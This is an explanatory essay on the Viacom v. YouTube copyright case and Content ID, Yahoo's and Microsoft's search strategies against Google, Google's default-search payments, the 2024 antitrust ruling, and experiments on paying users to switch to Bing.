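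Louis Stanton, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for YouTube in June 2010 without a trial. He accepted that a jury could find the company had welcomed infringing videos. But he held that only knowledge of specific clips counted, and that YouTube had quickly removed the ones it received notices about.

The appeals court agreed with him on the main question in April 2012. Cabranes (2012), in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, reasoned that a site can promptly remove a video only if it knows which video to remove. He also explained why the law mentions two kinds of knowledge: what a company actually believed about a clip, and whether it knew of facts that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Both kinds apply to specific clips.

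Even so, the court sent the case back because a reasonable jury could find that YouTube had known about some specific clips. It also told Stanton to consider whether YouTube had been wilfully blind, which the law firm Fenwick described as knowing that infringement is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The court rejected his view that a site can't control infringement without knowing about the particular clip. Control required "something more" than the ability to block a video, as JD Supra noted, but the judges left Stanton to decide whether YouTube had that control.

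Viacom then had to show what YouTube had known about individual clips. It said there were too many clips to do this and argued that YouTube should instead have to prove it had not known about them. Finnegan's *June 2013 Issue* (2013) reports that Stanton called this argument "ingenious" but rejected it because Congress had made copyright owners responsible for identifying what a site must remove. He ruled for YouTube a second time in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (2013). Loeb & Loeb's *Viacom International v. Google Inc* (2013) reports that he also found no proof that YouTube had been wilfully blind to the clips in the case or had the necessary control. Viacom appealed again, but the companies settled in March 2014 without disclosing the terms.

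The courts decided who had to find the infringing clips, but they never ruled that YouTube had grown without help from piracy. Viacom's own behaviour is a good argument for giving that job to the copyright owners. In 2010 Google said that Viacom had hired at least 18 marketing agencies to upload its videos, had made some of the videos look stolen, and had sent employees to copy shops so that nobody could trace the uploads. Viacom also sued over some clips that it had posted itself. YouTube's staff had little chance of telling which clips had permission if Viacom couldn't.

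That argument is weaker for whole episodes of well-known shows. In March 2006 Karim, who had left YouTube, sent its board a memo saying that users could still find episodes and clips of *South Park* and *The Daily Show*. He recommended removing "blatantly illegal" material without waiting for notices. YouTube's lawyers replied that its staff were already making spot checks that Karim didn't know about.

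### How Content ID works and how creators get paid

Software did more than the courts to calm the dispute. In 2006 YouTube began blocking exact copies of videos it had removed, by calculating a short code from each removed file and refusing any upload with the same code. Trimming a second from a video changed its code, so the block was easy to get round. In February 2007 YouTube started using another company's software to recognise soundtracks, and in October it launched its own system, Content ID.

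A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or programme. Content ID turns its sound and pictures into a fingerprint, a compact description that stays much the same when the video is shorter or blurrier. The system checks every upload for a match. If it finds one, it follows the owner's existing instructions, which may be to block the video, leave it up or collect money from advertisements shown with it.

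Suppose the skateboarding clip had a hit song in the background. Before Content ID, the record company had to find the clip and demand its removal, and it earned nothing whether the clip stayed up or came down. With Content ID, it could leave the clip up and take advertising money from it. By 2010 more than 1,000 media companies were using the system, and Google said most of them preferred earning money from clips to blocking them.

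A Content ID match doesn't show whether the uploader had permission or whether the clip counts as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. YouTube's lawyers had argued that many of Viacom's short clips might be fair use. Content ID applies the owner's instructions first, so it tends to favour owners in doubtful cases.

The companies also disagreed about who had delayed using this technology. Viacom called Google's conduct "high-tech extortion", claiming that until May 2008 Google refused to screen for Viacom's programmes unless Viacom granted a licence. YouTube said it had offered Content ID to Viacom as soon as the system launched, and that Viacom signed up in February 2008. Viacom didn't ask for damages for the period after May 2008, so the main legal fight was about a problem that had largely ended two years before the first ruling.

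In 2007 YouTube also began sharing advertising revenue with popular uploaders through its Partner Program. YouTube sells the advertisements shown with a creator's videos and, for ordinary videos, has long paid the creator 55 percent of the revenue. If a video contains someone else's song, Content ID may send money to the song's owner instead.

Fast Company Middle East credits these payments with starting the age of the professional YouTuber. They also made it harder for creators to switch sites. A hobbyist who moves loses some followers, but someone who lives on the income from videos could lose their livelihood. A new video site therefore has to offer creators money as well as viewers before it has many advertisers.

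### From heavy losses to $11.2 billion a quarter

For several years YouTube looked like an expensive mistake. *Google (still) loves YouTube* (Hempel, 2009) reported estimated revenue of only $240 million for 2008 and heavy losses. The size of the losses is unclear. One estimate put the annual cost of YouTube's network at $375 million, which is more than its revenue, while another put it at $83 million, which would have left $157 million for staff, payments to media companies and other expenses.

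Part of the trouble was that YouTube could show advertisements on very few videos. In 2009 it made money from about 13 percent of them, up from about 3 percent a year earlier. Jim Friedland, an analyst who thought the purchase was smart, still expected YouTube to bring in at most $1 billion a year by about 2014.

YouTube's revenue reached $54.2 billion in 2024 and passed $60 billion in 2025, according to Fortune. In the third quarter of 2026, its advertising alone brought in $11.2 billion, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026). At that rate, two days of advertising bring in as much as YouTube's total revenue for 2008. A large part of YouTube's revenue goes to creators and copyright owners, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish YouTube's profit.

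Fortune also cited a 2025 estimate that YouTube was worth $550 billion, 333 times what Google paid. That figure makes the deal look slightly better than it was, because Google paid in shares that have since risen enormously, and it spent heavily on YouTube afterwards. The purchase was still a good one after any reasonable adjustment for these factors.

In 2006, many people expected the purchase to turn out worse than it did. Mark Cuban, an internet billionaire, said that only "a moron" would buy YouTube, because copyright owners would sue it "into oblivion" as soon as a rich company owned it. Time found the price somewhat reminiscent of the late-1990s gold rush and asked whether YouTube would be the next Broadcast.com, the streaming company that Cuban had sold to Yahoo in 1999. But an investor told Fortt (2006), in *Google's smart to buy the best*, that Google had been humble enough to buy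 the leader, while Microsoft tended to think it could buy the second or third company in a market.

Cuban correctly predicted lawsuits, and Viacom sued exactly four months after the deal closed, but he was wrong about how they would end. Although a rich owner attracts lawsuits, it can also afford years of legal work and sign licences with the companies most likely to sue.

The doubts about revenue were also reasonable for a long time. In 2009 Josh Martin, an analyst who had criticised the price from the start, said events had proved him right. Judged by YouTube's accounts alone, his view was the stronger one that year. James McQuivey of Forrester Research disagreed with him. He said he would have made the same deal even if YouTube never earned back its purchase price, because it kept millions of viewers on a site that Google owned.

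Time also wrote that if a tenth of the $54 billion that advertisers spent on television each year moved to sites like YouTube, people would pity the founders for selling so cheaply. A tenth would have been $5.4 billion, which YouTube now earns in under seven weeks.

### Could YouTube have survived without Google?

Chen has said there was a high risk that YouTube would not have survived 2006 and 2007 without Google. Levine and Botha also remember YouTube badly needing help. All three have reasons to defend the sale, and Botha's firm had invested in both Google and YouTube. But newspapers were already describing the same problems in October 2006. Gaither and Chmielewski wrote that copyright trouble and bandwidth costs had dampened the founders' hopes of selling shares to the public.

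The best comparison is Veoh, a small video site that Universal Music sued in 2007. Veoh relied on the same safe harbour as YouTube and won in 2009, then again on appeal in 2011. But it had gone bankrupt before the appeal was decided, and its founder blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

YouTube was far more popular than Veoh, which would have helped it raise money and sign licences as an independent company. It might have survived by showing more advertisements and accepting harsh terms from the record companies, but it probably couldn't have spent three years losing money while it built Content ID and let its audience grow. In 2010 it would likely have been smaller, with more advertisements or stricter limits on uploads.

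Yahoo or Microsoft could probably have kept YouTube alive if either had bought it instead of Google, because both had servers, advertisers and enough money for lawyers. If Viacom had bought it, YouTube would have avoided one large lawsuit, but other studios might not have wanted to supply programmes to a competitor's site. We can only guess whether any of these companies would have left the founders alone or waited as long as Google did for a profit.

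### What the deal did to competition

Hitwise reported that YouTube had 46 percent of visits to video sites in September 2006 and Google Video had 11 percent. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the squares. The purchase raised this total by about 1,010 points, to nearly 3,800. US guidelines at the time presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than 100 points and left the total above 1,800.

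The apparent case against the deal depends on treating visits to video sites as the market. Nobody paid for those visits, and YouTube sold very little advertising. If the market were defined more widely, as all videos watched online, the deal would have raised little concern. In January 2007, Google and YouTube together supplied only about 16 percent of the videos Americans watched online, according to comScore.

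US authorities didn't block the purchase. It closed five weeks after Google announced it, only slightly longer than the standard 30-day waiting period for large mergers, so any investigation must have been short.

The purchase led Google to close its own competing product, Google Video. Some economists call this a reverse killer acquisition, because the buyer stops developing its own product after buying a better one. Google Video was losing badly to YouTube, so users probably lost little when it closed.

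A more serious objection is that YouTube might have become a rival to Google itself. According to an interview by Texas Standard, Google's main fear was that something else would replace it as the gateway to the web, and this was a major reason it paid so much. By 2009 YouTube was the web's second-largest search engine, after Google. Hempel noted that privacy and antitrust advocates were already worried about Google becoming the main place where people store, find and watch video.

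The critics have the advantage of hindsight, but the idea was conceivable in 2006. Cahan said in his July email that YouTube was attractive partly for its potential as a video search tool. YouTube could have competed with Google for searches and advertisers under a wealthy owner such as Microsoft, but on its own it would first have had to survive the lawsuits.

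## Yahoo: buying search companies and losing to Google

Three years before Google bought YouTube, Yahoo paid about $2.1 billion for two companies to compete with Google in search. Yahoo had the largest audience on the web, but by the end of 2008 Americans made three times as many searches on Google as on Yahoo.

### Why portals neglected search

In the late 1990s Yahoo, Excite, Lycos and AltaVista were becoming portals, sites that offered news, email, shopping and games so that visitors would stay. They made their money from banner advertisements, priced per thousand showings. A good search engine sends people to other sites, so the portals saw search as a cost they could outsource.

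*What Happened to Yahoo* (Graham, 2010) is an insider's account, as Yahoo bought Graham's start-up in 1998. At the time, big consumer brands and other internet start-ups were paying high prices for banner ads and didn't much care who saw them. In late 1998 or early 1999, Graham told David Filo, one of Yahoo's founders, that Yahoo should buy Google, because most of Yahoo's programmers were already using it. Filo replied that search was only 6 percent of Yahoo's traffic and that total traffic was growing by 10 percent a month. On those figures, Yahoo gained more traffic each month than its whole search service supplied. Graham didn't argue, because he hadn't yet realised how much more searches were worth to advertisers than other visits.

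Graham had also shown Jerry Yang, Yahoo's other founder, a way to rank shopping results by the merchant's bid multiplied by the amount customers usually spent. Yang didn't seem to care. Graham later decided that advertisers were overpaying for banners, so Yahoo would have earned less by charging them what its traffic was worth. If he was right, this was an example of the replacement effect, though he was inferring Yang's reasons 12 years later.

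Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, first tried to license their technology rather than build a company. In its corporate history, Google (2006) says Filo thought the technology was solid but advised them to start their own search company and talk to him again when it was fully developed. The head of another portal, whom Google doesn't name, told them that being "80 percent as good" as competitors was enough. Google had reason to like that story, but it fits what Graham remembers.

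### Did Excite turn down Google for $750,000?

Excite, then Yahoo's closest rival, came nearer to a deal. The people involved agree that Page offered his search engine to Excite and that its chief executive, George Bell, said no, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

| Version | Date | Price | Why the deal failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinod Khosla, an investor in Excite | 1999 | $1 million, reduced to $750,000 | Bell wasn't interested |
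| George Bell | "maybe" 1998 | $750,000 and about 1 percent of Excite | Page wanted Excite to replace its own technology |
| Steven Levy's book *In the Plex* | 1997 | $1.6 million | Page's results were too good |

Khosla's version comes from Weintraub's *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999* (2010). Bell gave his version to the Internet History Podcast, which also quotes Levy. BGR's *The Crazy Story Of How Larry Page Failed To Sell Google* gives the date and breaks the $1.6 million into $600,000 in cash, $700,000 in shares and $300,000 for Stanford University, where Page was a student. It also reports that Khosla responded with an offer of $750,000.

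That figure appears in every version, so it is the best supported of the prices. But it is misleading if Bell is right about the shares, because 1 percent of Excite was probably worth far more than the cash. The accounts may describe two rounds of talks, one about technology that Page still called BackRub and a later one about a small company named Google.

Accounts differ on why Bell refused. Levy, citing a member of Page's team, writes that a search for "Internet" brought up Chinese pages on Excite and useful guides to web browsers on BackRub. Bell supposedly objected that visitors who found what they wanted would leave, taking Excite's advertising revenue with them. Bell calls the story "baloney" and says that Excite ran hundreds of searches over several weeks and saw little difference. He says he refused because throwing out the work of hundreds of engineers would have damaged a company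 that was proud of its technology. Bell was there, but he also has the most to gain from an account that makes the decision look sensible.

### From customer to competitor

On 26 June 2000 Yahoo and Google announced that Google would supply web results to Yahoo's users. Yahoo was by far the biggest search site, and the deal let it offer better results without building its own search engine.

Yahoo's use of Google's results also advertised Google. StatMarket, a firm that tracked which search sites sent visitors to other web pages, found that Google's share of those visits worldwide rose from about 1 percent in June 2000 to 32 percent in April 2002, according to Writers Write's *Google Gaining On Yahoo According to StatMarket* (2002). Yahoo's share fell from about 46 percent to 36 percent. These figures left out the searches that Google answered for Yahoo, so Google's rise came from people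 going directly to its own site. Both sites showed Google's web results, so better results can't be the whole reason people moved. StatMarket's Geoff Johnston thought Yahoo had made Google more visible.

Terry Semel, who became Yahoo's chief executive in 2001, tried to buy Google. In an interview that Neowin reported, Semel said he had dinner with Page and Brin and asked what their business was, since Yahoo, their biggest customer, paid them only $7 million a year. The founders wanted $1 billion and said they didn't want to sell. At a later dinner, the price was $3 billion. According to a 2018 Fortune timeline, Yahoo offered $3 billion in 2002 and Google declined. But a Yahoo spokesperson said that Google's founders had named both prices and Yahoo had offered neither, according to Search Engine Journal's *Terry Semel of Yahoo Interview Notes by Jeff Jarvis*. Semel's first-hand account gives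 little reason to think that Google was for sale at $3 billion.

By then Google was selling advertisements as well as supplying search results. In May 2002 it won a contract to provide both to AOL, an internet provider with 34 million members. It beat Overture, which had invented the search advertising auction, even though Overture offered more money, as Page recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Partnerships* (2002). Yahoo was now sending its users' searches to a company that competed with it for visitors and advertisers.

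So Yahoo bought replacements. In March 2003 it finished buying Inktomi, which supplied search results to other companies' websites. Yahoo told regulators the price was about $290 million. In July it agreed to buy Overture for $1.6 billion, and the price had reached about $1.8 billion when the deal closed in October. Overture had more than 88,000 advertisers, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It also owned two search engines, AltaVista and AlltheWeb. In *subtle overtures*, Dash (2003) was struck that Yahoo had ended up with AltaVista, which Dash had once expected to kill Yahoo.

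Yahoo dropped Google and switched to its own search technology in 2004. Internet News' *Search Industry Gains Clout* reported that Google's share of American searches fell from 79 percent to 44 percent that year, according to Danny Sullivan, the editor of Search Engine Watch. Sullivan seems to have credited each search to the company whose technology answered it, so much of the fall came from Yahoo and Microsoft taking back their own users' searches, not from people leaving Google.

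| Share, percent | Yahoo | Google | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | about 46 | about 1 | StatMarket: visits sent to other pages, worldwide |
| February 2004 | 30.0 | 34.7 | comScore: searches, United States |
| December 2008 | 20.5 | 63.5 | comScore: searches, United States |

The 2004 figures come from Battelle's *Info Porn* (2004), and the last row comes from Comscore (2009). The first row isn't comparable with the others because it covers a different area and measures something else.

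Yahoo's plan seemed to be working for a period that the table doesn't show. In June 2005, more than a year after the 2004 reading, comScore still put Yahoo's share at 30.4 percent and Google's at only 36.9. A year later Yahoo had fallen to 28.5 percent and Google had risen to 44.7. Yahoo's new search engine was evidently good enough to keep its users for a while. Yahoo's more obvious weakness was in advertising.

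### How the advertising auctions worked

Overture, then called GoTo, began auctioning search advertisements in 1997. Advertisers bid an amount per click on a search term and appeared in order of their bids. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, explain the flaw in the first version, which charged advertisers exactly what they had bid. If the second-highest bid was $2.01, the leader had no reason to pay more than $2.02. The runner-up would then bid $2.03, and so on. Advertisers bought software to change their bids constantly, and whoever had the fastest software gained an advantage unrelated to the value of a click.

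In February 2002 Google introduced an auction in which each advertiser paid only enough to keep its place above the next one. Advertisers no longer had to keep trimming their bids to avoid overpaying. Overture later adopted this pricing but still ranked advertisements by bid alone. Google ranked them by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was its estimate of how often people would click.

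Suppose two advertisers want the only ad space beside searches for "garden shed". The figures are invented, and the example ignores the extra cent the winner pays.

| | Bid per click | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank selling home loans | $2.00 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Shed maker | $1.00 | 40 | 0.04 |

Overture would show the bank's advertisement, because the bank bid more, and charge it the shed maker's bid of $1.00 per click. Ten clicks would bring in $10 for every 1,000 searches. Google would show the shed maker's advertisement, because its score of 0.04 is higher than the bank's 0.02. The shed maker would pay 50 cents per click, the lowest price that kept its score level with the bank's (0.02 divided by the shed maker's click rate of 0.04). Forty clicks would bring in $20, twice what Overture would earn, and people looking for a shed would see an advertisement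 for sheds.

Google's method doesn't always earn more. If the bank got 40 clicks and the shed maker 10 instead, both systems would show the bank. Overture would still charge it $1.00 a click and collect $40, while Google would charge 25 cents and collect $10. Ranking by bid alone does badly when the highest bidder offers something few searchers want, and that must have been common enough to matter. In July 2006 Semel admitted that Yahoo was earning less from its searches than Google and that "it is costing us a lot of money", as Fox News reported.

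### The delay to Panama

Yahoo's response was a new advertising system, code-named Panama. It would rank advertisements by quality as well as bid, a model that ClickZ's *Yahoo to Delay Ad Platform Upgrade* called "Google-like." Advertisers would also get better tools for testing wordings, targeting locations and forecasting results. One analyst expected the system to raise revenue immediately by 15 to 20 percent, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Delays Search Marketing Overhaul*.

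In May 2006 Yahoo said it would start introducing Panama in the third quarter and finish by the end of the year. Two months later Semel announced a delay of two or three months, and Yahoo's shares fell 18 percent the next morning. Semel said that Yahoo wanted more tests, that advertisers had asked for time to adapt their own systems, and that a failure during the Christmas shopping season was too big a risk. These reasons are believable for a three-month delay, but they don't explain why Yahoo, which had owned Overture since October 2003, was only now replacing a ranking method that Google had improved on in February 2002. Panama was now due to be fully working in early 2007, five years after Google's improvement.

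Panama also came too late to make up for the users Yahoo was losing. Yahoo's share of American searches fell by about a quarter, from 28.5 percent in June 2006 to 21.6 percent in February 2008, according to comScore figures in ABC News' *Google Search Share Up, Yahoo and Microsoft Down*. Even if Panama had raised revenue per search by the full 20 percent, Yahoo would have had a smaller share of the market's revenue than before. Semel stepped down as chief executive in June 2007, and a month later Fortune (2007) wrote that Yahoo no longer seemed to be in the same league as Google.

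### Why buying worked for YouTube but not for Yahoo

Yahoo's search purchases were worth the money, but they failed in their purpose, which was to catch Google. Edelman and colleagues put Yahoo's 2005 revenue at $5.26 billion and report a common belief that more than half of it came from search auctions. If so, a business that had cost Yahoo $1.8 billion brought in at least $2.6 billion that year, before Yahoo paid the other websites that carried its advertisements. In early 2008 Microsoft offered $44.6 billion for all of Yahoo. Ulanoff (2007), in *Why Semel Failed Yahoo*, argued that Semel's Yahoo had done very well and looked bad only next to Google.

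The biggest difference from the YouTube purchase is that Yahoo bought technology and advertisers but had to supply the audience itself. YouTube came with a fast-growing audience that visited the site directly. Inktomi and Overture worked behind other companies' sites, so hardly anyone visited them directly. AltaVista had its own users, but it had been losing ground since at least 1999, when its share of search visits fell by 6.5 percentage points in less than a year, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo! Remains Ruler of Search Referrals*.

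Yahoo couldn't count on that audience to stay, because multi-homing, or using several competing services, is very easy in search. People don't need their friends to use the same search engine, and they lose no followers by trying another. *Majority of Searchers Use Multiple Search Engines* (McGann, 2005) reported a Nielsen//NetRatings study from early 2005, which found that 71 percent of people who searched on Yahoo also used Google or Microsoft's MSN. The equivalent figure for Google's users was 58 percent. Most of Yahoo's searchers could easily compare it with a rival, so Yahoo could lose a great many searches over a small difference in quality. Google had far more protection in video because of YouTube's network effects.

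Timing also mattered. Google bought YouTube while YouTube led its market and was willing to sell. Yahoo had its best chance in 1998, when Google's founders were looking for a buyer or a licensing deal, and by 2003 it could only buy companies that Google was already beating. Inktomi and Overture together cost Yahoo about 70 percent of the $3 billion price that Google's founders had reportedly named.

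Integration was a problem for Yahoo, mainly in advertising. Google could leave YouTube largely alone, while Yahoo had to fit a directory, three search engines and an advertising auction into its own site. Yahoo had its own search running the year after it bought Inktomi, but the advertising system took more than three years. Google had only one search engine and one auction to improve, and it moved quickly. Its index grew from a billion pages in June 2000 to more than four billion in February 2004.

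Yahoo's managers may also never have wanted to win at search as much as Google's did. Dan Rosensweig, the chief operating officer from 2002 to 2007, told Fortune (2016) that "we were a media company" and that beating Google at search hadn't seemed likely. The focus on media paid well, with revenue rising from $717 million in 2001 to nearly $7 billion in 2007. That focus also makes it doubtful that Google would have developed the same way if Yahoo had bought it for the $3 billion. Graham remembers that product managers at Yahoo decided what to build and programmers carried it out, and Google's engineers might not have stayed long if they had to work that way.

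## Microsoft: building a search engine against Google

Microsoft was better placed than Yahoo to compete with Google. It was a software company, it made the operating system on nearly all personal computers, and in the early 2000s most people reached Google through its browser, Internet Explorer. By its own estimate, Microsoft spent close to $100 billion on search over two decades. Yet in 2020 its search engine, Bing, handled only about 6 percent of American searches, while Google handled nearly 90 percent.

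The replacement effect does not help explain this, because Microsoft earned its money from Windows and Office, and a successful search engine would have reduced that income very little.

### From MSN Search to Bing

MSN Search opened in 1998 as part of Microsoft's portal. It showed results from Inktomi and later advertisements from Overture, so when Yahoo bought both companies in 2003, Microsoft depended on a competitor for much of its search business. Microsoft launched its own search engine in February 2005 and its own advertising auction in 2006, after Google had already spent years improving its search engine and auction.

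Microsoft renamed its search engine Windows Live Search and then Live Search, which probably made it harder for people to remember. Microsoft's share of American searches fell from roughly 15 percent in mid-2005 to 8.3 percent in December 2008, according to comScore.

Owning the browser did not stop Microsoft's share of searches from falling. In 2006 Microsoft added a search box to Internet Explorer that sent many users' searches to its own engine unless they changed the setting. Google complained to the US Justice Department, which took no action because the setting was easy to change. Google also made a deal with Dell to put its search on new PCs. In 2008 Microsoft began refunding users part of the price of products they found through Live Search and bought, but this made little difference.

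In February 2008 Microsoft offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, or $31 a share, 62 percent above the previous day's price. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted a larger search business. The two companies together had about 31 percent of American searches, against Google's 59 percent, and one search engine could serve both audiences at a lower cost. Yahoo's board said the offer was too low. Ballmer raised it to $33, Yahoo held out for $37, and he withdrew in May. By November Yahoo's shares had fallen below $10.

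Microsoft was probably lucky not to buy Yahoo. Yahoo was already losing users to Google, and Microsoft would have had to combine two portals, two search engines and two advertising systems.

Microsoft got most of what it wanted from Yahoo a year later, for far less money. It launched Bing in June 2009, and in July it signed a ten-year agreement, with no upfront payment, to supply Yahoo's search results. Yahoo gave up its own search engine and kept 88 percent of the revenue from searches on its sites for the first five years.

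| Share of US searches, percent (comScore) | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 65.0 | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| December 2011 | 65.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Bing nearly doubled its search share in two and a half years, but Google's share did not fall. Yahoo and Microsoft's combined share rose only from 28.1 percent to 29.6 percent, so most of Bing's gain came from Yahoo, its partner. The growth was also expensive, with Microsoft's online division losing about $2.6 billion in the year to June 2011, slightly more than its revenue.

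comScore's figures covered desktop computers, where Microsoft was strongest. As people began searching on their phones, Windows became less useful to Bing, because nearly all smartphones ran Apple's or Google's software and came with Google as the default. Google's share of American searches on phones was almost 95 percent by 2020. Bing did eventually become a decent business, and Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising passed $12 billion in the year to June 2023. It just never became a serious threat to Google.

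### How clicks improve a search engine

Search engines improve by recording what people do with the results. Suppose someone searches for how to fix a dripping tap, opens the top result, comes back after five seconds and then spends ten minutes on the third. The third page was probably more useful. If enough people do the same, the engine can move that page up. Better results attract more searches, and those searches provide more evidence about which results are good. This resembles a network effect, although people don't need to know who else uses Google to benefit from it.

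A small engine gets plenty of clicks on common queries but has trouble with rare ones. In an invented example, page A satisfies 60 percent of the people who see it and page B satisfies 50 percent. The engine shows each page to half the searchers and compares how many were satisfied. The example assumes that Google receives 16 times as many searches as Bing, close to the real ratio in 2020.

| | Searches | Chance that B appears at least as good as A |
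|---|---|---|
| Uncommon query, on Google | 1,600 | under 0.01 percent |
| Uncommon query, on Bing | 100 | 18 percent |
| Very rare query, on Google | 160 | 12 percent |
| Very rare query, on Bing | 10 | 50 percent |

With ten searches, Bing would do little better than chance at choosing between two pages. Real search engines do better because they also use the text of each page, the links to it and clicks on similar queries, but they have to choose among thousands of pages.

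Figures from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* show how far Google's competitors trailed it in search. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined, and 19 times as many on phones. In a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Bing would have needed 17.5 years to collect as much user data as Google collected in 13 months.

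These numbers don't show how much more data would improve Bing. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, argued in 2015 that the benefits of additional data were modest. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), using Bing's internal logs. They measured how often people clicked on a result for queries new to Bing, and how that rate changed as Bing gathered more data about each query. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 percent to 24.8 percent.

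The relationship they found is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If Google has 16 times as much data as Bing, the gap is four doublings, each worth about a third of a percentage point. The researchers call this the most speculative part of their work because it depends on strong assumptions. It also describes an engine that already has a lot of data. On a logarithmic curve, going from a thousand searches to two thousand helps as much as going from a billion to two billion, so a start-up might gain far more from Google's data than Microsoft would.

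### Paying to be the default

To keep searches coming, Google also paid about $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The largest payment went to Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 for making Google the default in its Safari browser. Apple received 36 percent of Google's revenue from Safari searches, according to testimony at the trial.

Android phones worked differently, because Google owns Android. Phone makers could use the basic software for free, but to include Google's app store they needed a licence that required them to install Google's search box and its Chrome browser. Under separate contracts, Google shared revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that didn't install a competing search engine. About half of all American searches went through browsers and devices covered by Google's contracts. Another 20 percent came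 from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google was also the default.

Satya Nadella, who became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014, testified that he would have accepted losses of up to $15 billion a year to get Apple's business. Eddy Cue, who negotiated for Apple, testified that no price Microsoft could have offered would have persuaded him.

Some arithmetic makes Cue's answer less surprising. Suppose Google earns $10 from every 100 Safari searches and pays Apple 36 percent, or $3.60. Bing has fewer advertisers and earns only $5 per 100 searches. If Apple switched to Bing and 30 percent of searches went back to Google anyway, Bing would earn $3.50 from the remaining 70. Even if Microsoft paid Apple all of it, Apple would still be worse off. These figures are invented, but Bing did need more searches to attract advertisers and more advertisers to pay for the searches.

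Google also had a strong reason to keep paying to be Safari's default search engine. In 2020 it estimated that without the default it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and a net $28 billion to $33 billion in revenue. This resembles Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption argument, but a default shuts competitors out less completely than a patent does, because anyone with an iPhone can change it.

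### What the court decided in 2024

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and other states followed with their own suit. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results, though not in search advertising as a whole. Google could raise the price of text advertisements without worrying much about losing advertisers.

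Mehta blamed the default contracts. As he later summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the contracts effectively froze the market by keeping competitors from getting enough searches to improve and discouraging new companies from trying to compete.

Google's defence was that people used it because it was better. Larry Page had said in 2012 that competition was "only a click away", and Google's lawyers argued that Apple and others chose Google for its quality. Mehta agreed with much of this, calling Google the best search engine in the industry and crediting its engineers and business decisions. But the law forbids a company from using unfair means to protect a monopoly, even one it earned.

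Decent evidence supports Google's side. In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google as Firefox's default search engine in America with Yahoo, which was getting many of its results from Bing. Many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla made it the default again in 2017. In 2021 a lawyer for Google told a European court that "Google" was the most common search on Bing.

Bing's share of searches on Microsoft's own browser suggests that quality alone didn't decide which search engine people used. Bing is the default on Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, and had about 80 percent of searches there, compared with 6 percent overall. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because people who care about using Google often install Chrome, leaving Edge with those who don't mind Bing, but the gap is still large. Google had also tested what would happen if it made its results noticeably worse, and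 concluded that it wouldn't lose much revenue.

This evidence does not clearly show whether people use Google for its quality or out of habit. Those who stay may prefer it, or they may never have tried anything else, and market shares would look the same either way.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and his co-authors ran an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers, and each installed a browser extension that recorded searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96 percent used Google for most of their searches. The researchers then randomly assigned one group to carry on as before and the others to receive different offers.

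| Offer to Google users | Switched to Bing | Stayed with Bing, of those who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.2 percent | not applicable |
| $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then choose again | 58 percent | 33 percent chose it |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81 percent | 60 percent after two weeks, 46 percent after two months |

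The first result looks very good for Google. When the researchers guided people through changing the setting, so that effort and forgetfulness played no part, almost everyone still picked Google. Among the few who started on Bing, 14 percent switched to Google when asked to choose.

But after two weeks, the people in the second row also made a free choice, and a third of those who had switched to Bing kept it. That is about 19 percent of everyone who was offered the money, compared with 1.2 percent of those who had to choose without trying Bing first. In the exit survey, 66 percent of those who kept Bing by choice said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google learned much less, presumably because they already knew what it was like.

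The last group wasn't asked to choose again, and after two weeks 60 percent were still using Bing. In the previous group, which was asked, only 33 percent wanted it. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because more people accepted the two-day offer, but most of the difference probably comes from inattention, as people didn't get round to switching back. In the exit survey, 42 percent of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch or were too lazy, while 38 percent said they preferred it.

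Many users hardly cared which search engine they used. A $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31 percent for two weeks. Others cared a great deal, and even $25 raised that share only to 74 percent.

The researchers also secretly made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid by reversing the order of its ordinary results. These users noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. With a standard error of 2.9, the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. So people may not respond much to quality even when they notice it, which is consistent with Google's own test.

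Allcott and colleagues used the results to model the American desktop market, where Bing had an 11 percent share. They estimated that Bing's share would rise to 24 percent if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. The first version of the paper, by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), put the gain at 15 points rather than 13. In both versions, Google would still have about three-quarters of the market.

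That supports both Google's claim that most people like it better and the government's claim that Google's share is larger than its quality deserves. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers wrote that Google is better than its competitors, but that people overestimate the difference. A default protects Google mainly by keeping most people from learning that the difference is smaller than they think.

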